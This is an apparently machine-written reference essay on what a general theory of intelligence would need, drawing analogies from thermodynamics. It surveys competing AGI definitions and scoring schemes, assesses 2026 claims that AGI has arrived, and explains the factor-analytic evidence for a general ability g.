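# What a general theory of intelligence would require, and how far AI research is from one

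## What would count as a theory of intelligence?

A general theory of intelligence would explain what intelligence is, why some animals, people and machines have more of it than others, and what its limits are. Several disciplines work on parts of the question. Psychologists study how scores on different mental tests correlate, neuroscientists study brains, and computer scientists build learning machines and prove theorems about idealised ones. None of these fields has produced a generally accepted theory.

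Some engineers who have built machines with a wide range of abilities already call those machines generally intelligent. In the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated in 2026), Pei Wang treats such claims as personal opinions because researchers have not agreed on what the phrase means.

### Basic terms

AI researchers usually describe an agent, which is a system that acts, and its environment, which is whatever the agent acts on and observes. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent's moves. A task is a goal in some environment and a way of scoring success. Most current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a procedure gradually adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs score well on examples or trial runs. Generalisation means performing well on cases not in the training data.

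Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, illustrate the idea with two newcomers to a town. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocer and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to an address she has never visited or find a way around rush-hour traffic.

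A narrow system performs well only on the kind of task its makers built or trained it for. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. General intelligence is the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and it comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares point to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. A variant of its algorithm later broke records at chess and also did well at Atari video games. Each game still needed its own training run, so the learning algorithm was more general than any one program it produced.

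Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, usually set at or above human level. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, observes that this vocabulary places narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence on a single line with humans as the benchmark. A theory of intelligence would have to settle whether intelligence can be ordered this way.

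### Thermometers, engines and thermodynamics

A theory of intelligence would explain why intelligent systems behave as they do, and would therefore cover cases that nobody has tried. It is easily confused with a definition, which fixes what the word refers to, a measure, which assigns numbers to intelligence, or a recipe, which gives the steps for making it. People developed all four for heat, but at different times, sometimes centuries apart.

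Measures came early. Galileo was gauging temperature in 1592 by the height of water in a tube, which air drew up as it contracted, and about a century later Daniel Fahrenheit made a mercury thermometer. As the encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* stresses, neither needed a theory of what heat is. But thermometers with different liquids gave different readings, even when their makers had marked them all at 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. New York University lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, give this comparison in degrees Celsius:

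| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reading the tubes more carefully would not reveal which liquid was right. Experimenters could declare mercury the standard, but that would be a convention.

Engineers also knew how to build steam engines long before they had a theory of them. By the 1820s steam engines were draining mines, forging iron and driving ships. Yet the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), complained that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance". Engineers did not know whether air or alcohol vapour would work better than steam, or whether there was a limit to how far engines could be improved.

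Carnot answered without considering how any particular engine was built. Every heat engine takes heat from a hot body and passes it to a colder one, producing work on the way. An ideal engine that wastes nothing can run backwards, using work to carry heat from cold to hot. Suppose some other engine could get more work out of the same heat. Part of its output could drive the ideal engine in reverse and put all the heat back where it started, with some work left over. Repeating this would produce endless work from nothing, which is impossible, so no engine can do better than the ideal one, whatever substance it uses, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of the heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between boiling water (373 kelvin) and ice (273 kelvin), the limit is about 27 per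 cent.

The theory then led to a better measure of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) that even the air thermometer, the best instrument of the day, supplied only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it relied on one particular substance. Thomson used Carnot's result to define a degree by work, without reference to any liquid or gas, so that a unit of heat descending by one degree yields the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

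Carnot reached his result while wrongly believing that heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric. Scientists only later explained temperature by the motion of molecules. In *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (2022), the philosopher of science John Norton also finds a contradiction in the idealised process at the centre of Carnot's argument, whose states must be in unchanging equilibrium even though the process moves forward. So a theory can be wrong about the underlying stuff and have untidy foundations, and still give a limit and a scale that building more engines would not have given.

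AI research has definitions of intelligence, many measures of it and a method that works. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the situation of people who could make fire but knew nothing about combustion.

### Levels of explanation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem for its purpose. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. For example, a cash register adds up prices (computation), column by column with carried digits (algorithm), using gears or transistors (implementation). Each level only partly determines the one below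 it, since many algorithms perform addition and many machines can run each of them.

Deep Blue's engineers could explain it at all three levels. The makers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, know the hardware, the training rule and every arithmetical operation, but for the most part they do not know which algorithms the training has produced. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar gap in neuroscience in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*. Neuroscientists can describe single neurons in detail, and anyone can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but very little connects the two descriptions.

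Accounts of intelligence can also be top-down or bottom-up. A top-down account characterises a system by what it achieves, without explaining how it works internally. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" this way, to mean capabilities rather than the processes behind them. A bottom-up account derives what a system can do from its parts, training and resources. It need not describe the smallest parts, just as Carnot needed only two temperatures to derive the limit on a heat engine's efficiency.

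Top-down accounts are easier to test, but performance alone is poor evidence about causes. *Do we, can we, have a science of intelligence?*, an essay critical of AI leaderboards, cites Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 speculation that a program able to beat the best chess players would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue later won without being generally intelligent. Hofstadter's hunch about what chess requires was reasonable, but he had no bottom-up account to check it against.

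### Deleting the word

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky proposed a simple test for telling explanations from labels. The test is to remove a word from a supposed explanation and see whether the sentence loses any content. He aimed it at the word "emergent", and one of his examples was the claim that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, which gives us no new predictions about minds. He did not object to the statement that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, because it refers to a specific model that can be judged on its merits.

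Five years later, *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), a close parody by a blogger writing as XiXiDu, applied the test to Yudkowsky's own subject, intelligence. For example, one claim is that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. Without the mention of intelligence, the claim is that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, which is no vaguer about how this would happen.

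The blogger Yvain thought this went too far. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, since it rules out a head start or opponents who weren't trying. Saying that a general won because of intelligence likewise rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck. An explanation can be real without describing the muscles or neurons involved. Yudkowsky had made a related point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player cannot foresee Kasparov's moves but can predict that Kasparov will win, much as a passenger being driven through an unfamiliar city can predict arriving at the airport without predicting any of the turns. To make that prediction, the passenger has to know where the driver is trying to go and trust the driver's competence.

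In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu conceded that the word "intelligence" explains something, but restated the complaint that the concept is too vague for anyone to estimate how probable or how large an AI's advantage would be. Another commenter added that victories are hard to use as evidence of intelligence, because one general in sixteen would win four evenly matched battles by luck alone, and even a skilled winner might be skilled only at battles.

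XiXiDu was right about size. The word "intelligent" does about as well on the deletion test as "hot" would have before thermodynamics. It helps sort cases and often predict the outcome of a contest, but it provides no way to measure amounts of intelligence or to tell a broad ability from a narrow one.

### The missing theory of generality

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose case against building superintelligence leans heavily on the concept, admit as much. ["There isn't yet a mature formal theory of 'generality,'"](they write) 

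and what they offer in its place is informal: one intelligence is more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. They cannot say how to count environments or grade challenges, so the phrase "a wider range" has no exact meaning. A note mentions the formal definition of "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not treat it as the missing theory.

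Parts of the subject already have a mathematical treatment. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of scoring a predictor by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. If an event has a true probability p and the predictor reports q, the average score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is highest when q equals p, so the rule rewards accurate probabilities. Someone who knew this could have guessed, long before ChatGPT, that the rule would be a good way to train a predictor. But the rule doesn't show which learners will predict well in unfamiliar situations.

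There may be no general theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is one, because human brains evolved when people were chipping handaxes, yet they later designed nuclear reactors without a special region for doing so. They conclude that something in those brains must serve many purposes. They accept that a language model may have no description that is both short and complete, but they compare it to a burning log. Chemists understand fire even though nobody can predict where each ember will fly. The handaxe argument is good evidence that one mechanism can serve many tasks, but weaker evidence that the explanation is short or that the same explanation covers both brains and language models.

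### Five requirements

Researchers have no agreed standard for what a theory of intelligence must do. The following list is this reference's own yardstick, and it owes a good deal to Carnot and Thomson. A general theory of intelligence should:

1. apply to any system, whether animal, human or machine;
2. compare systems without an arbitrary choice of tasks;
3. explain why some designs generalise and others do not;
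4. predict a system's abilities before anyone builds it;
5. give the limits on intelligence above human level, and the returns to having more of it.

Carnot wanted principles for "all imaginable heat-engines", since a theory of steam alone could not show whether air would work better. An account of intelligence in terms of neurons or schooling is similarly limited when applied to an octopus or a language model. Yet people still judge machines by their likeness to humans. According to a summary from the University of Cambridge's CHIA (2026), a recent article in *Science* argues that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, still influences discussion of AGI years after researchers largely dropped it as a benchmark. Much of the evidence for a general theory will come from humans, because they are the best-studied example of general intelligence, but the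 theory should not be stated in terms specific to them.

The requirement about tasks raises Thomson's problem again. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation often relies on ad hoc metrics with no coherent theory behind them, which can produce contradictory results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts average about 70 per cent and leading models had reached 85 to 88. It also cites evaluations of AI agents in which the best systems managed only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. Whether AI systems were above human level depended on the tasks and on which humans took the test.

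Romero and colleagues propose to grade each question, for each ability, by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly. A question's level is −log p to a chosen base, so with base 10, one in a hundred people would answer a level-2 question correctly. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples. If the extrapolation is sound, this deals with the unrepresentative human sample, but the scale then depends on humanity as a mercury thermometer's scale depends on mercury.

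The comparison with temperature also has a weakness. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a blog post by a member of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, considers two models, one better at programming in Python and the other at translating Latin. Which is more capable depends on how much each task counts, and it is hard to see how a single number could capture both abilities. It is also unclear whether to measure the model alone or together with its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. A theory could therefore meet the second requirement with a profile of several abilities, provided it explained why it included those abilities and not others.

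The word "general" adds nothing to a theory of intelligence unless the theory explains how learners generalise, which success on familiar tasks does not reveal. Alice and Beth may both reach the hardware store on time every day, even if one knows the layout of the town and the other has only memorised a route. The difference appears only when the road is closed. A theory should identify what in a learner's design, data or training leads it to form something like a map when a list of routes would have scored just as well.

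Predicting results in advance is the hardest test of a theory of intelligence, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits results already known. Carnot thought a theory of heat complete only when it could "make known beforehand" the effects of heat on any body. Advance prediction also matters in practice, because a test can detect a dangerous ability only in a system that already has it. It would be enough to work out, from a system's design, training data and computing power, which kinds of task it will master and roughly how often it will fail. The theory would not have to predict each output, just as people could expect Kasparov to win a chess game without predicting each of his moves.

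Above human level there are no people to serve as examples, and test scores are little help because they stop at 100 per cent. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already plays perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against one. Nobody has established a comparable limit for scientific research or military strategy. The returns to greater intelligence are just as uncertain. One commenter on XiXiDu's post suspected that a prodigy would gain a great deal from learning the basic shape of the world quickly and rather little after that, while Yvain expected the advantage that humans have over dogs to continue beyond the human range, but both were extrapolating. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence also assume a scale for measuring it, and there is no agreed scale so far.

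## How is general intelligence defined, and do the definitions agree?

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over nearly any operation that needs human intelligence. Four years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the same phrase for a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. As Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), that book described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were created.

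Gubrud defined general intelligence by comparison with the human brain, while the book's description does not mention humans. Researchers still use both approaches, and their definitions often conflict.

### Definitions without a human yardstick

Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition has a mathematical form and applies to both an octopus and a chess program. Kei-Sing Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that a program for generating pictures has no clear environment or goal. Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more that a chosen set of judges cannot tell from the originals. This covers picture generators, but Ng accepts that it also covers a species producing offspring. A definition that broad includes things with very little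 in common for a theory of intelligence to explain.

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his account, an intelligent system has limited computing power, must respond in time, and faces problems it has no ready method for. Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an artificial scientist.

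These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. A chess program that looks up the best move for every position would get full marks for chess from Legg and Hutter but none from Wang, because it never adapts. Language models are harder to classify. Training changes them enormously, but a typical model's parameters stay fixed once people start using it. It can still pick up a new rule from a few examples in a conversation. Whether that is enough adaptation depends on how much importance one gives to lasting change.

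### Definitions that compare machines with people

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) groups this definition with two similar proposals. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 that progress towards human-level AI be measured by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

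Economic definitions concern something people care about, and employers would notice if a machine met them. But they treat unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, as if it required no intelligence. Whether a machine meets them also depends on wages, prices and laws, which are not properties of the machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds that a product can earn billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

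*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance separately from generality. A system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, "competent" at the median of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general but only emerging. Most earlier uses of "AGI" correspond to the competent level.

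Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the same distinction in an interview with George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He considers pocket calculators superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, so he thinks AGI arrived when machines mastered language. However, the levels do not settle which tasks count toward generality. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed requiring a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee, which a chatbot cannot do without a body.

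In March 2026 Google DeepMind followed the levels with a more detailed plan for measuring AGI. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the machine outperforms. There is no overall score, so strong reasoning would not hide a poor memory.

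The framework measures what a system can do but not how, which in Marr's terms keeps it at the computational level. The only profiles so far are hypothetical. Good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to create them.

### How GPT-5 scored 57 per cent

Hendrycks and colleagues had already put numbers on a similar idea. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for it they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test scores and that most modern IQ tests follow. Ten domains carry ten percentage points each, and a total of 100 per cent signifies AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

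| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each figure is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. GPT-5 earned its seven points for reasoning with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what people believe, half marks for finding general rules from examples, and nothing for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the player must work out a hidden rule from feedback on each attempt. For memory retrieval, GPT-5 got four out of six points for fluency, which includes listing many uses for a pencil, but none of the four for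 avoiding invented facts. It scored zero for memory storage because it could not retain new experiences, such as a film a user had shown it the previous weekend.

Engineers can partly make up for this by giving a model long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they use a lot of computation and fail on tasks that involve weeks of accumulated detail.

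The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5's score would fall to 48 per cent if the three memory domains together counted for half the total, and rise to 68 per cent if knowledge, literacy and mathematics together did instead. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say that other choices could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could reach 90 per cent overall with no memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

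Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the adding up itself. A sum lets strength in mathematics pay for amnesia, while in people and in complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole. Fourati rescales each domain to a score s between 0 and 100 and uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57. Lower values of p penalise weak domains more severely. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together:

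(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

A single zero wipes out everything else, so GPT-5 and GPT-4 both score nothing. Fourati actually reports 16 for GPT-5, because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The 16 is an artefact of that choice, since a replacement a thousand times smaller would halve it. As a compromise, Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. (These figures use an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 totalled 58.)

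The geometric mean has the opposite fault to the sum because it is too sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1 per cent, its ordinary average would barely move, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39. People grade these tasks by hand, so one lenient mark could cause that jump. Choosing between the averages requires knowing enough about how minds work to say how far one ability can substitute for another, for example whether a very long set of notes is as good as a memory.

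Tests designed for people may also not be valid for machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a 2026 critique of such evaluations, reports that language models' scores on human psychological questionnaires did not predict how the models ranked on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These questionnaires measure attitudes, so the finding does not apply directly to tests of memory or reasoning, but a test that works on people still needs to be checked on machines before anyone relies on it for them.

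GPT-5 is now an old model. Hendrycks and colleagues' web page of scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, used the same table. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore illustrates the method but does not show what current models can do.

### Which humans?

Definitions that compare AI with people use different comparison groups. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult who has mastered all ten domains, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues use a cross-section of adults who finished secondary school. OpenAI's charter implies a comparison with the people who do each job now. An AI that programs better than nearly all adults could still be worse than most professional programmers, because most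 adults cannot program.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison with no fixed reference point. People vary in schooling, culture and access to tools. They also aren't general in any formal sense, since they are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and very poor at large-scale arithmetic. Goertzel likewise told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

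Majumdar instead defines an agent's generality relative to an explicit probability distribution over tasks, μ, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources, B. Generality is the agent's average performance within B on tasks drawn from μ. Changing either μ or B can change which of two agents is more general. On this view, a claim that a system is AGI is incomplete, and therefore neither true nor false, unless it specifies the tasks and budget.

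One reply is that people use incomplete and vague terms successfully all the time. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace everyday concepts with more exact ones. Carnap thought a replacement should be similar enough to the old concept, exact, simple, and above all fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws. He thought it pointless to ask whether the replacement is correct. For example, "fish" once included whales, and that concept was good enough for zoologists to start with. They later narrowed it because the narrower concept fitted what they had discovered.

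"General intelligence" may be useful in the same way. We can see that a person has more of it than a pocket calculator without setting an exact threshold. But Carnap also studied a less encouraging case, the dispute over the meaning of "probability". He thought the scholars involved were often discussing two different things: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and the frequency of an event in the long run. No broader concept covered both, and better evidence could not have settled the argument.

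The term AGI seems to cover several different concepts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the levels of AGI, the score for an educated adult, and a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It concludes that these are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that "intelligent", like "healthy", both describes and praises, so people who agree on every fact about a machine can still disagree about which of its abilities matter.

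### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

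The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. For several other tests, including Turing's, the only available results came from earlier GPT models.

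Against the definitions above, the evidence looks like this:

| Definition | What would satisfy it | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Strong results across a very wide range of environments | Strong on many tests, with no agreed way to combine them |
| Adapting with limited resources (Wang) | Coping with new problems on little knowledge and computing power | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but after very expensive training |
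| Matching an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in ten domains | No published score |
| Doing economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforming people at most of it | Mixed results on work-like tests, and no measure of the share of all work |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | The median of skilled adults on most mental tasks | No percentiles for a broad set of tasks |

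This evidence cannot confirm Brockman's claim, even under OpenAI's own definition. The claim is easiest to defend under Agüera y Arcas's definition, which requires generality but no particular level of skill. However, under that definition AGI arrived years before Astra, so Astra's release did not mark its beginning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet, a standard that counts against Astra however well it performs.

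Some of the evidence around the claims concerned a model other than Astra. Within days of the statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it.

Aguilera Briones had found a similar split using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The study examined the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed an educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under the levels of AGI, the ten-domain score and the definition by learning efficiency. The result was unclear for economic definitions, because nobody had shown how much human labour the systems could replace. Aguilera Briones alone chose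 the definitions and judged the claim against them, so other judges might reach different results for some definitions.

### The argument in Nature

The most careful case that AGI already exists appeared as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In it, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They used a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and said machines should be compared with individual people. They argued that because no individual is free of error or competent in every field, it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

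Chen and colleagues considered three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest tier requires a system to hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was more than people require of a human before calling them intelligent.

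They also answered several objections. One is that models invent facts, but people also have false memories. Another is that models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays no worse than one who took one. A third is that models wait for instructions, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, and an oracle that always answered correctly would be intelligent.

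Several philosophers were unpersuaded by the comment when they discussed it below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' report on it. Daniel Story noticed that the definition shifts from the tasks humans can do to a narrower set, because Chen and colleagues call it a bias towards humans when critics mention tasks that involve a body. Will Conner thought that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations, and that the Oracle example assumes otherwise without arguing for it. Both objections are fair. The chess example has a similar weakness. It shows that learning a skill slowly doesn't make the skill worse once someone has it, but the dispute is about whether the ability to learn new skills is part of intelligence.

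In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI as success on tests, when the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but people became less confident when evidence was thin and the models did not. Their dismissal of AI mathematics is outdated, because they wrote when the main examples were isolated problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and by September Astra was solving nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. This doesn't affect their point about confidence, because a system can do research-level mathematics and still misjudge how much it knows about a news website.

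The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to any definition based on behaviour. A large enough look-up table could give a good answer to every typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person gives good answers, we have reason to think they produced them in roughly the way we do, but we lack that reason with a machine. Maudlin is right that something could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent. His example is less relevant to real machines, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe. A language model is vastly smaller, so it must do something other than look up every answer. Whether that process counts as intelligence depends on how it works.

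*AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* by Alfredo Vannacci (2026), argues that statistical prediction of the next piece of text is enough to explain language models' behaviour without mentioning intelligence. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. But we can know the rule used to train a model without knowing what the training produced. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's standard also implies that people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

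## Is intelligence one ability or many?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Defining words, doing mental arithmetic and mentally rotating shapes seem to have little in common, yet scores on almost any two such tests correlate positively. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly in step. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

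Spearman's explanation was a single general ability, which he called g. If he was right, a theory of intelligence has one main thing to explain. Otherwise, it may have to explain several unrelated abilities, or why unrelated abilities go together.

### How factor analysis finds g

Factor analysis is a way of explaining many correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors. With one factor, the model for a person's score on test i is

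scoreᵢ = aᵢ × g + eᵢ

The number aᵢ, the test's loading, is how strongly the score depends on g, and eᵢ covers luck and anything peculiar to that test. If all scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48. Factor analysis starts with the correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, and g accounts for half the variation in scores. In human data, g accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent. Smaller factors, such as one for spatial tests, account for some of the rest.

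The factor appears across different sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which test batteries that different psychologists built independently gave g factors correlating above 0.95. The factor also helps to predict people's education, job performance and health. But Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is this statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause it. One can accept the regularity without accepting any of the proposed causes, which have included Spearman's "mental energy", the speed of the brain and a particular network of brain regions.

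### Correlation without a common cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that these correlations could arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 elementary abilities that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25. If each elementary ability has a variance of 1, each test score has a variance of 50, and the shared abilities give the two scores a covariance of about 25. The tests therefore correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5.

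More generally, a test that draws on a fraction p of the abilities and one that draws on a fraction q correlate at about √p × √q. A single factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same pattern. Factor analysis of Thomson's imaginary tests would therefore yield a strong g that accounts for half the variation, even though this g would be only a kind of average over 100 unrelated abilities.

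The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, known as mutualism. In their account, abilities begin independently but help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more of an arithmetic lesson, for instance, and arithmetic in turn makes other lessons easier. With just two abilities, their final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + c × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c × x₁

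where K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would reach alone and c is the strength of the help. Even if K₁ and K₂ are unrelated (and vary equally), the final levels correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). Fairly weak help, with c = 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.47.

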